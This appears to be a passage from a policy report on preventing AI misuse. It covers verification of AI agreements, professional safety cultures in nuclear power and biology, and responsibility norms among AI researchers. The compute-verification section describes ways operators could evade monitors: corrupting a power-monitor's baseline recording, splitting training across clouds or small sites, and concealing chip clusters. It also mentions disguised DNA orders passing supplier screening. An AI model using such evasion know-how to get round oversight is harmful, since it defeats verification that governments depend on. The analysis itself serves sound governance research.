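The wording of a promise also affects how easily others can check whether it has been kept. The 2015 agreement defined violations by intent, which is hard to verify. A promise not to break into hospitals at all would be easier to check than a promise not to do so for profit. Governments may prefer the vaguer wording because it is harder to check.

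A private company can serve as the independent observer instead of an international organisation. Porter argues that FireEye's figures helped the 2015 US-China agreement survive, because a few ambiguous incidents might otherwise have persuaded Americans that China was ignoring it. But Porter thinks companies should only supply information, and governments should decide whether to accuse anyone. A company whose customers are mostly in one country would also have trouble convincing the other country that it was neutral.

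### Promises to test AI models

Suppose the United States and China promised, in the AI talks they began in 2026, that no company would release a frontier model until a government institute had tested whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The two governments could check some of this today. Each could publish the date and results of every test, and the other could buy access to the model after its release and repeat the tests. Foreign testers could remove the safeguards from an open-weight model before testing it, but they would see only what customers can see of a closed model unless the company cooperated, as OpenAI did with AISI.

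Checking whether a company had tested the right model would be much harder. The company could submit a weaker version or keep a stronger one for its own use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests running tests inside a protected area of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved and reveals neither side's secrets. The chip could also help confirm that the tested model is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips could resist an attack by a well-funded state.

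*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. AI has no comparable test that would reveal a harmful outcome before it happens. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside a model, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

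*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses how states might decide when to relax limits on AI. It warns that they could define a condition precisely and still lack evidence that all of them trust. For now, a government could more easily verify that its rival had run a certain test than that the rival's model was safe.

### Promises about computing power

Most research on verifying AI agreements is about computing power, because chips are physical objects and very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides this verification into tracking new chips, finding hidden ones, and making sure monitored ones are not used for anything forbidden.

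Tracking new chips looks feasible. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors at a handful of factories could follow each chip from production to a registered data centre. A country that wanted to cheat would have to steal chips in transit or build its own factory, which today would be too large and complex to hide.

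Finding the chips that already exist is harder. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings housing them for only 15 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten think more searching would trace many of the rest but leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site that size needs big cooling towers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container. A program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below. These figures assume no concealment. If a government tried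 to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden clusters of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require monitoring of clusters equivalent to as few as 16 H100s, about 600 times smaller than satellites can reliably find. It would therefore depend on governments declaring their chips and on people reporting those who did not.

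Scher and Thiergart say that once inspectors know where the chips are, they could immediately visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using cameras that reveal tampering, like those the IAEA uses, checking for hidden rooms, and studying the records of companies that supply data centres with specialised parts other than chips.

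Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could also report on their customers. Under one scheme in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), they would tell the US Commerce Department's export control bureau twice a year how much computing power each customer had used. A customer could get around this by splitting its work among several cloud companies, so the companies would have to share information with each other.

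Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Training a model uses electricity in a different pattern from running one, and software has identified training with 95 percent accuracy from power use, network traffic and similar data. But the operator was cooperating in those tests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted in April that nobody had systematically tested the method against people trying to disguise their work.

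Kimpson (2026) has since run such a test in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recording 23.4 hours of the electric current flowing to AI chips. Kimpson taught a program what permitted work looks like so that it would flag anything else. The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short stretches of forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. When the operator alternated between permitted work and secret training, the program detected all 188 attempts, usually within a few seconds.

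The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but at that rate each monitor would raise about a thousand false alarms a year, and a large data centre might need many monitors. The method also depends on the operator being honest at the start. The monitor learns what is normal from a recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and miss it later, without any sign that something is wrong.

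Other tools are less advanced. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would capture all traffic in and out of a cluster so that both sides could check it later, but the design is still schematic. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results, but that requires a data centre that both governments trust with their secrets. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that most of the methods they studied needed years of development, and they worried especially that a cheater could spread one training run over many small sites.

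The draft treaty requires owners to switch off a group of chips if inspectors cannot be confident about what the chips are doing, so the response doesn't have to wait for proof of a breach. The treaty's drafters compare this to American slaughterhouses, which may not operate unless a government inspector is present. It would be a good rule if countries accepted it, but a government that distrusted the inspectors would see it as a way for rivals to close its data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after a violation.

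Even perfect monitoring of computing power would do little about most misuse. It could show who was training a large model, and perhaps delay a dangerous one. But using an existing model takes far less computing power than training one, as the low cost of AISI's simulated attacks suggests. Satellites would not detect an attack on that scale, and to an honest cloud company the attacker would look like any other small customer.

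### Promises about a state's own agencies

A government might also promise that its intelligence services and police would not use AI for certain purposes, such as shutting down foreign power grids or tracking peaceful critics. This is the hardest kind of promise to check. An agency can run an open-weight model, or one of its own, on a few chips in a secret building. Foreign inspectors would have nothing to count, and no intelligence service would let them in.

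Outsiders could still check some of the effects of hacking. If an agency attacks a foreign power company, the victim and its security firm can study the intrusion and compare it with earlier ones, as FireEye did with the Chinese groups. They may not be able to tell whether the attackers used AI. Governments would therefore do better to promise not to attack hospitals or power grids by any means than to promise not to use AI for hacking. The UN norm on critical infrastructure already takes this approach. But this approach would not help with espionage, which victims often don't discover for years.

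AI companies sometimes discover that state-linked attackers are using models the companies host, but a company would find it much harder to report its own government than a foreign one.

Domestic surveillance is even harder to check from abroad, since the victims may never learn which program identified them. A country could publish its surveillance rules and let independent judges review each case. Foreigners could then see whether the judges ever refused a request, but not the cases an agency never brought to them.

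The best evidence would probably come from insiders. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes are likely to work and could help verify many kinds of claims. People, rather than instruments, first exposed the Soviet and Iranian programmes. But the Soviet informants had to leave the country first, and someone working for a secret police force today would take much the same risk. Insiders' evidence would also be hard to confirm without access, and the accused government could deny it, as the Soviet Union did after the anthrax leak.

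The fourth premise therefore holds fairly well for big data centres, if governments agree to inspections, but poorly for what secret agencies do with models they already have. States also disagree most about whether such use by secret agencies is misuse.

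## A culture of responsibility in nuclear energy, biology and chemistry

Inspectors cannot get into most of the places where a technology could be misused, so preventing misuse depends heavily on the people who work there. In the game with two developers, a company whose researchers would be ashamed to release a dangerous model held back even when nobody could catch it. Nuclear engineers, biologists and chemists have spent decades trying to build that kind of restraint into their professions. Their experience tests the third premise, that stated expectations change conduct, on individuals and companies rather than governments.

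### Safety culture after Chernobyl

In April 1986 operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, lost control of a reactor during a test for which they had switched off several safety systems. The IAEA's nuclear safety advisers introduced the term "safety culture" in their report on the accident that year. *Safety culture*, a web page by Ukraine's nuclear operator Energoatom, lists the lack of such a culture among the causes of the disaster. In 1992, however, the advisers blamed the reactor's design more than they had at first.

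The IAEA advisers' *Safety Culture* (1991) says an organisation has a safety culture if its structure and its people's attitudes ensure that safety problems get "the attention warranted by their significance", ahead of everything else. In such an organisation, workers ask what could go wrong before they start an unfamiliar task, and what to do if it does. Managers do not base bonuses on output alone. They learn from mistakes and discipline people only for gross negligence or repeated failings, because staff who fear punishment will hide their errors. Governments are part of the culture too, since they pass the safety laws and pay for a regulator that can work without interference.

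The advisers expected every organisation to respond, "But this is what we do already", so they listed things to check, such as whether staff follow the procedure when there is a quicker way, and what managers tell people who are worried about delays in restarting a reactor. They did not think it was enough to follow the rules mechanically. But seven years later, the IAEA (1998) admitted that the practical side of the idea was still not widely known.

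### How biologists came to use the phrase

In 2001, anthrax letters sent to American journalists and senators killed five people. The FBI concluded in July 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a longtime employee of the US Army's infectious disease institute, who died before any trial. The National Academies' *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) describes how policy then turned to identifying dangerous insiders before they could act.

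The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on biological research that could be misused, considered psychological tests, credit checks and polygraphs, but found no persuasive evidence that they would identify someone who would misuse this research. Simple arithmetic helps explain why. Suppose 10,000 people work with dangerous pathogens and one of them is planning an attack. A test that catches 90 percent of attackers and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else would flag about 200 innocent people and might still miss the attacker.

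The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommended strengthening the "culture of responsibility" in laboratories, and its *Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility* (2011) describes how to do so. In such a culture, scientists consider how others could misuse their results, carry out and communicate their work in ways that reduce the risk, and hold one another to account. The practical advice is mostly good management. The guidance advises laboratories to check references by telephone, discuss security at ordinary meetings and give people several ways to report concerns. It also recommends letting people who are exhausted or grieving stop handling pathogens for a while without penalty.

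A culture of responsibility is broader than a code of ethics, which the board considered one possible tool. It also goes beyond what the law requires. A university that confirms only a former employee's dates of employment is probably acting legally, and its lawyers may insist on it, but the board called this kind of silence irresponsible.

A story about the biochemist Paul Berg in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) shows how a culture of responsibility differs from individual conscience. In 1971 Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause uncontrolled growth in hamster cells, and some people feared that it caused cancer in humans. Robert Pollack, a younger scientist at another laboratory, telephoned to ask why Berg wanted to do this. Berg dismissed the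 worry at first, then talked to colleagues and dropped the experiment some months later. He may have followed his conscience, but only after a colleague had felt entitled to object. Cobb also notes that Berg went ahead with a related experiment that interested him more, so the sacrifice was modest.

### When the danger is deliberate

Safety culture was designed to prevent accidents, which almost nobody at a nuclear power station wants. An accident could kill the workers and bankrupt the owner, so they have good reason to help each other find mistakes, even if they disagree about how much to spend on safety.

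This common interest is much weaker in cases of deliberate misuse. The victims of a biological attack may live on another continent, and a laboratory that published a technique used in the attack years earlier may never learn that it contributed. An insider who plans an attack works against the culture. A lenient policy on mistakes encourages honest technicians to report accidents such as spills, but it gives a thief no reason to report a missing vial.

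Openness is less clearly good for security than for safety. Engineers prevent accidents by telling other plants about faults, but a full description of a weakness in the security fence would help an intruder. Governments face the same problem with each other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) discusses Ding's research on American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. The IAEA now defines a separate "nuclear security culture", described in its *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities*.

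Watching colleagues for bad intentions can also damage the trust that makes people report ordinary mistakes. The NSABB's list of worrying behaviour includes sabotaging colleagues' research and doing laboratory work outside one's official project, which are fair grounds for concern. It also includes unexplained absences and becoming withdrawn, which quite a few doctoral students with no bad intentions would show at some point. The board wanted protection for people who are wrongly reported as well as for those who report them.

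Learning from experience is also harder for laboratories than for power stations. A power station has small faults every month, and its managers can see whether the number is falling. Attacks by insiders are so rare that nearly every laboratory has none, whether or not its culture is good. The board acknowledged that success in reducing the insider threat is "not directly measurable".

All of these measures concern people inside the institution. Colleagues have no chance to notice an outsider who reads a published paper and orders the ingredients. The professionals who matter most in stopping outsiders are those who decide what to publish and those who sell the materials.

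### Asilomar, 1975

By 1974 biologists could splice together DNA from very different organisms, and some of them feared they might create a dangerous new microbe. That July a group led by Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to resume them. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), many molecular biologists had only rudimentary training in handling dangerous microbes, and their laboratory habits often reflected their hurry to make discoveries. People sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with a cotton plug for protection.

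The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out the terms for ending the pause. Most of the work could go ahead if researchers matched their precautions to one of four levels of estimated risk. At the lowest level, they had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat or smoke at work. The next level prohibited pipetting by mouth, and the highest required airlocks, showers and filtered or incinerated air. For riskier experiments, they also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Researchers were to postpone some experiments, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of an organism that could make a harmful product.

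These norms are exact, and they changed what people did. The pause is one of the better examples of professional restraint, because ambitious scientists gave up months of work in a competitive field when no law required it. The rules that followed had more force. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) wrote guidelines based on the conference, and every institution that takes NIH money has to comply. Private companies that took no NIH money complied voluntarily (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

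The restraint may not have prevented any harm. Berg (1995) wrote that scientists had carried out millions of such experiments in twenty years with no documented hazard to public health, and that those who had seen no risk in 1975 were now thought to have been right. The NIH relaxed many of the rules as evidence came in. That change still counts in favour of the conference, since the participants had said the rules should start strict and change as they learned more.

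Asilomar has a large gap as a model for preventing misuse. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the participants that recombinant DNA was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" but that the meeting would not deal with the question. One working group wanted the final declaration to call for a treaty against engineering microbes for military purposes. According to Cobb, the organisers left this out, partly because some participants thought it raised a philosophical question about the freedom to do research. The declaration said only that scientists should not do certain experiments with the containment then available.

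The Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to make biological weapons with recombinant DNA. It sent three internationally respected scientists to the Asilomar conference, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). Asilomar is not evidence that scientists can restrain deliberate misuse, because the scientists there took that subject off the agenda, though discussing weapons would probably not have stopped a programme that a treaty failed to stop. Their rules were mostly meant to prevent accidents, which would have made them and their own staff ill first.

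### The Hague and Tianjin guidelines

Chemists and biologists later wrote texts that address misuse directly. In 2015 chemists from more than 20 countries, working with the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, drew up the Hague Ethical Guidelines. The guidelines' core principle is that people should use chemistry to benefit humanity and protect the environment. Other topics include education, safety and security, accountability, and oversight. For instance, under the guidelines chemists should teach students that others can misuse chemicals and knowledge, and supervisors should make sure staff do not use laboratories for illegal or harmful purposes.

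The guidelines list what a code should contain so that universities, companies and chemical societies can write their own. An international group of chemists used them the following year in drafting a Global Chemists' Code of Ethics.

The ten principles of the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021 do much the same for biology. Under the guidelines, scientists should consider possible misuse at every stage of a project, including publication, and institutions should provide training and oversight. The guidelines grew out of a proposal by China and Pakistan to members of the Biological Weapons Convention. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of national science academies, led the work. American and Chinese scientists agreed on a text about biological misuse when their governments agreed on little,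 which is encouraging for the second premise.

Neither text provides much evidence for the third premise. Both are mostly statements of principle, and a chemist could endorse all of the Hague guidelines without changing how they work. Neither includes a way to find out who has adopted it or whether behaviour changed afterwards. They may still help a lecturer who wants to add a class on chemical weapons, or a junior researcher who needs something to cite when objecting to a project.

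### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have gone further than a declaration. A biologist sends a company a genetic sequence online and receives the physical DNA by post. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported using mail-order fragments to build horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. Someone trying to make a dangerous virus without an existing sample would probably need such a supplier, which supports the first premise, that misusers depend on things others control.

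In 2009 several of the largest suppliers of synthetic DNA formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common procedure. They compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences. An expert reviews any match, since harmless organisms share many genes with harmful ones. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA, and it can refuse the order or contact the authorities. The US government published similar voluntary guidance in 2010.

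The companies spend money on screening and turn some customers away, so it passes the test of a real sacrifice. The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80 percent of the world's capacity for making genes. But an attacker needs only one careless supplier. If nine companies in ten screened perfectly and the attacker tried them at random, he would need about ten attempts on average to find one that did not. Screening is therefore much more useful if companies report suspicious orders, because then each failed attempt could lead to an arrest.

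Even companies that screen orders can miss things. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a test in which they ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's approval, and 36 sent the DNA. The fragments were harmless by themselves, and the buyer was a real biosecurity organisation, though it does no laboratory work. The result still suggests that a sincere and widely shared voluntary commitment can fail against somebody who is trying to get around it.

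Screening also puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because a rival that skips it can save money and deliver sooner. In 2024 the White House published a framework under which researchers with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that screen. Like the NIH guidelines, it would have used research money to reward careful practice. In May 2025 a new administration ordered officials to revise it.

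### What life scientists said they had done

The best-known figures on whether biologists change their work come from the National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009). In 2007 the American Association for the Advancement of Science emailed a questionnaire to 10,000 of its members in the life sciences, chosen at random from about 24,000 with working addresses. Only 1,570 people completed it, a response rate of 16 percent, or 20 percent counting partial answers.

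Of the 1,744 who answered the question, 260, or 15 percent, said they had acted on worries about misuse. Some had abandoned a project or ended a collaboration, and others had kept results to themselves. They made most of these decisions before publication, while planning experiments or choosing partners. Several members of the committee behind the survey had expected fewer because they judged by the small number of papers that scientists changed or withdrew.

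People who care about biosecurity were probably more likely to reply. If nobody who ignored the question had ever acted, only 2.6 percent of all 10,000 would have done so. The committee warned against applying the results to American life scientists in general. The figures are self-reported and do not show that the changes made anyone safer. Some respondents mentioned concerns about foreigners as security risks, which the committee thought might explain some of the avoided collaborations. A biologist who drops a Chinese or Iranian colleague because of their nationality may call this responsible, but doing so may do more to damage research than to prevent an attack.

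The survey also asked which measures people supported.

| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| Lead researchers make the first assessment of whether their work could be misused | 87% |
| Scientific societies have codes of conduct | 82% |
| Institutions make training mandatory | 55% |
| Tighter limits on access to certain pathogens and toxins | 47% |
| More federal oversight | 26% |
| Restrictions on publishing some findings | 21% |

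Support dropped as the measures took more control away from scientists. Even the enthusiasm for codes was rather shallow, as 66 percent did not know whether the societies they belonged to already had a code that dealt with misuse.

Training might close this gap. Malcolm Dando and Brian Rappert, two British specialists in biological weapons policy, held discussion seminars with life scientists in many countries in the 2000s. They found that most participants had thought little about how their work might contribute to weapons. A seminar can clearly make people aware of the problem. To find out whether it changes their work, researchers would have to follow trained and untrained scientists for years and compare what they did as well as what they said.

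Institutions could measure their culture better than an emailed questionnaire does. The *Culture of Biosafety Biosecurity Self Assessment Framework*, from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), advises laboratories to combine surveys with interviews, records and observation of how people behave, and to bring in outside experts.

So the third premise holds for some scientists some of the time. It has the most support when the expectation is specific and backed by an employer, funder or close colleague, as with the NIH guidelines. There is much less evidence for it when the expectation comes from a general declaration.

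### Do codes keep regulators away?

Critics suspect that scientists adopt codes mainly to avoid outside regulation. Berg lent this some support when he recalled, as quoted in *Trust in Science*, that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". In Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of the few non-scientists invited to Asilomar remembers being there to warn the scientists how severe society's sanctions would be if a dangerous microbe escaped. The historian Susan Wright goes further in *spineless again*, a blog post by Biosafety Now, a campaign group to which she belongs. She argues that the conference was a political event meant to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls, and that the organisers therefore had to exclude the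 most fundamental questions, including military use.

An essay republished by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves. The guest list gives this criticism some support. Nobody attended from Science for the People, a left-wing group critical of genetic engineering. The group sent a document, which one of the organisers said most people "just read and threw away".

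If the aim was to keep politicians out, it failed for several years. Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH in 1975, describes hearings, town meetings, bills in Congress and attempts to stop the research in court. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* finds that the American debate in these years turned to how to regulate the research and whether the public should have a say. Congress did not pass a law, but the scientists still had to follow rules because the NIH could withhold their funding.

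A norm can be useful even when people have mixed motives for following it. Many people drive carefully because they fear a fine, and they still hit fewer pedestrians. But a profession may choose the rules that burden it least and present them as sufficient. The survey suggests that many biologists would have been happy with that.

The main reply to the critics is that regulators can't learn much without help from the people they regulate. The microbiologist Ronald Atlas pointed out that compulsory checks on staff tend to happen at hiring, while trouble often develops years later, when only colleagues can notice it. At the time of the NSABB's guidance, the American government renewed its security check for people who handle the most dangerous pathogens every five years, and the check could miss minor convictions. Regulators also have trouble writing rules for experiments that nobody has done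 before. The IAEA's advisers likewise gave the operator the main responsibility for safety and warned regulators against rules so detailed that they get in the way.

This is a good argument for having responsible professionals, but it does not show that regulation is unnecessary. The IAEA's advisers put the law at the top of their scheme and wanted a regulator with real powers. The DNA companies show why both are necessary. An experienced biologist at the company might notice an odd order among thousands that an inspector would probably miss. But if the biologist turns the order down, only a law can stop a less careful competitor from filling it.

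## A culture of responsibility in AI research and AI companies

In most countries, anyone may train an AI model without a licence or a professional qualification, whereas nuclear power stations need a licence and laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens must vet their staff. More therefore depends on what people in AI expect of one another. The 2018 report that called for a culture of responsibility in AI suggested building one through education, ethical statements and standards, protection for whistleblowers, and more balanced public stories about AI. The results of these proposals are a good test of whether stated expectations change how AI developers behave.

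### What researchers think about misuse and their own duties

Many people who work on AI doubt that it does more good than harm. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compares the opinions of 76 academics and industry professionals in the field with those of 212 members of the public, collected in 2025. Among the professionals, 46 percent thought AI's present effect on society was negative, and 51 percent expected its future effect to be negative. Among the public, the figures were 83 and 77 percent. The sample was small, mostly European, and recruited partly through university mailing lists and Reddit. Loakman and Lin suggest that some of the pessimists stay in the field to steer it in a better direction. Good salaries and interesting problems may also keep them there.

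Misuse is the most common worry, by a small margin. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts picked their three greatest concerns for the years to 2030 from a list of 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of the experts. If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5 percent.

The largest survey is *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026). They emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, about three quarters of them from people at universities and research organisations. The survey included a question about what one thing worried people most about AI. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 percent, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use at 9.9 percent. Only 3 percent of answers named irresponsibility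 by developers or users.

Two thirds of these researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should answer for their real-world effects. O'Donovan and colleagues had expected weaker agreement, but the question didn't specify which people, so a doctoral student could agree while thinking of the head of a large company. The survey also found some signs of what they call a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for research and everyone else is responsible for how it is used. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), a fuller report on the same survey, adds that researchers and the public disagree about who should be responsible for using AI safely.

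In an older survey by Dafoe and colleagues, a large majority of the 524 machine learning researchers thought that institutions should review research for possible harms before publishing it. The respondents also overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. The American biologists surveyed in 2007 were much less willing to accept limits on publication, although a review is milder than a restriction.

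### Education

Soon after the 2018 report appeared, a group of Stanford doctoral students wrote in an essay republished by the online AI magazine The Gradient that nobody had ever explicitly taught them to discuss the ethics of their work or given them a reason to. They pointed out that training for lawyers, doctors and engineers includes, or increasingly includes, good practice for preventing misuse.

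Progress since then has been slow. For their study of civilian AI, Boulanin and colleagues held five workshops between 2022 and 2025 for graduate students in AI and related subjects, and four round tables with their teachers. They found that science and engineering courses rarely cover the possible harms of research. New York University, Delft, Umeå and Tallinn are exceptions, having made some effort to include ethics and responsible innovation.

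Boulanin and colleagues want researchers to learn responsible innovation, which means listing the ways their work could do harm or good, estimating how likely and how large each effect is, and changing the design accordingly. This is easier for some kinds of work than others. Someone who writes an algorithm for controlling a swarm of drones can see that an army or a terrorist group might want it. Many of the students did more theoretical work and said it took quite some imagination to think of a harmful use.

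Even a student who can think of a way their research might be misused has little reason to act on it. Universities promote people for publishing and give them no credit for weeks spent assessing how others might misuse a result. Many large universities have a board that can advise on this, but researchers usually have to approach it themselves, and professors said junior researchers often don't, sometimes even when the rules require it. Boulanin and colleagues recommend discussing social effects within technical classes and having senior academics set an example. This seems sensible, since students notice what their supervisors spend time on. But there is little evidence on whether such teaching changes what researchers do years later, and the same is true of the biosecurity seminars of the 2000s.

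### The research-culture principle

The Asilomar principles, the best-known ethical statement by AI researchers, predate the 2018 report. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, brought researchers to Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975, and published 23 principles for AI. One of them calls for "a culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency" among researchers and developers.

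Future of Life Institute's *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration* collects comments on this principle from academics. All of them liked it but had doubts about carrying it out. Susan Craw, a computing professor, thought it would work better in universities than in companies, which compete with one another. The philosopher Susan Schneider expected that some governments would ignore it. John Havens, who ran an ethics programme for the engineers' association IEEE, wondered what such a culture would mean in practice and wanted a next step. Patrick Lin, another philosopher, said there was no AI community that could have a culture, only a combination of programmers, roboticists, statisticians and others.

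Havens's criticism is probably the most serious. The principle doesn't say what anyone should do, so nobody can break it. It also doesn't mention misuse, which transparency can sometimes make easier.

Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, defended the principle as a way to get people committed before anyone had a strong incentive to act differently. His argument was good in 2017, but that incentive soon arrived. Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who co-wrote the 2018 report, gave a more practical reason for hope. Companies needed skilled AI researchers so badly that the researchers could make demands about which projects they worked on, as well as about pay and perks.

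### Impact statements and checklists

Conferences influence researchers more than a declaration does, because researchers' careers depend on getting papers accepted. In 2018 a group of 46 academics and other researchers proposed that people who publish new computing research explain how it could harm society. Two years later NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every paper to include a section on its broader impact.

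*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes how this worked. The organisers wanted authors to consider "nefarious uses" as well as benefits. Reviewers checked whether authors had addressed the question adequately, but could not reject a paper on the basis of that section alone. If a technically strong paper raised ethical concerns, the organisers sent it to special advisers. They did this with 13 of the more than 9,000 submissions. The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors rewrote the impact section or removed problematic data.

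According to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), authors had limited official guidance on writing the statements, and it included a note for theorists who saw no foreseeable effect on society. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) recounts that the organisers replaced the separate section with a checklist in 2021. One question was whether the authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) cites several studies that found researchers often skip such statements or write as little as possible.

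The checklist at least mentions misuse. A copy appended to an unrelated paper on simulated survey respondents, *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), gives disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance as examples. It also lists remedies that authors could discuss, such as restricting access to a model or monitoring its use. Authors who answer "no" or "not applicable" should explain why.

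The best evidence on how authors fill in these forms comes from EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, which published the checklists for its accepted 2025 papers. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. In the main conference, 53 percent of authors did not report discussing any potential risks of their work. Authors were much more likely to report technical details, such as their experimental setup.

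Authors who answer "no" to a checklist question are supposed to justify it. Of 2,074 "no" answers, 213 had no justification and another 721 had one of ten words or fewer, together 45 percent. Some authors who said they had discussed risks cited a section that covered only technical limitations. About 6 percent of the checklists contained contradictions.

These figures need some caution. A short justification can be a good one, since a paper on parsing medieval Latin may have no risks worth discussing. But "risks" includes bias and privacy, so the share of authors who considered deliberate misuse was probably well below the 47 percent who said yes. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count, among other changes, but this would probably make poor justifications longer rather than better. An earlier study they cite found that papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates, and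 that some authors had given the same answer to every question. Authors who believe that a "yes" helps them have a reason to tick it regardless of what they have done.

Ethics review at NeurIPS remains gentle. According to the conference's call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026), they mainly see papers that ordinary reviewers have flagged, and they advise rather than decide. The conference may reject a paper that grossly violates its code of ethics, but this is rare, and in past cases it invited the authors to revise and resubmit. The review also comes late, since many authors have put their papers online before any reviewer sees them. The biologists in the 2007 survey mostly acted on their worries much earlier, when a conference has little influence.

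### What a company adds and takes away

A researcher who moves from a university to a large AI company gains colleagues whose job is to prevent misuse. Big companies employ specialists in biology, chemistry and security, pay outsiders to attack their models before release, and watch for suspicious customers afterwards. Boston Dynamics, which makes robot dogs, developed ways to detect when someone has armed one. Companies told Boulanin and colleagues that such measures had let them detect or quickly stop many forms of misuse, though they had an interest in saying so.

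Companies also learn from what their customers do. When OpenAI tested its early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, it looked mainly for malware and misleading political content. After release, it found people using them to advertise dubious medical products and act out racist fantasies. An academic who publishes a model may never find out about such uses. Small companies are often in the same position. Several asked Boulanin and colleagues for simple checklists because they couldn't afford a safety team, but the EMNLP results suggest that a checklist alone would not help them much.

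Working for a company also makes it harder to act on one's conscience. Many employees are partly paid in shares, which may be worth far more than their salary and may lose value if a launch goes badly. Colleagues at other companies can't advise them on a model they aren't allowed to hear about. Company representatives told Boulanin and colleagues that publishing details of their safety tests could help attackers get around the safeguards. This is a fair point, but the same secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests are any good.

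Competition can also override internal caution. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google and Anthropic reportedly rushed out their own products. Many safety staff at OpenAI later left because they thought the company was taking too little care over testing and safeguards. A safety team without the power to delay a launch can be overruled on the release date, even if its assessment is excellent.

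Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* found that AI experts at universities were much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence that companies would use AI responsibly. This may be because industry experts know more about the safeguards, because people who distrust AI companies don't apply to work for them, or because people come to trust whoever pays them. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but either of the last two would leave companies with fewer internal critics.

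### Staff who acted on their views

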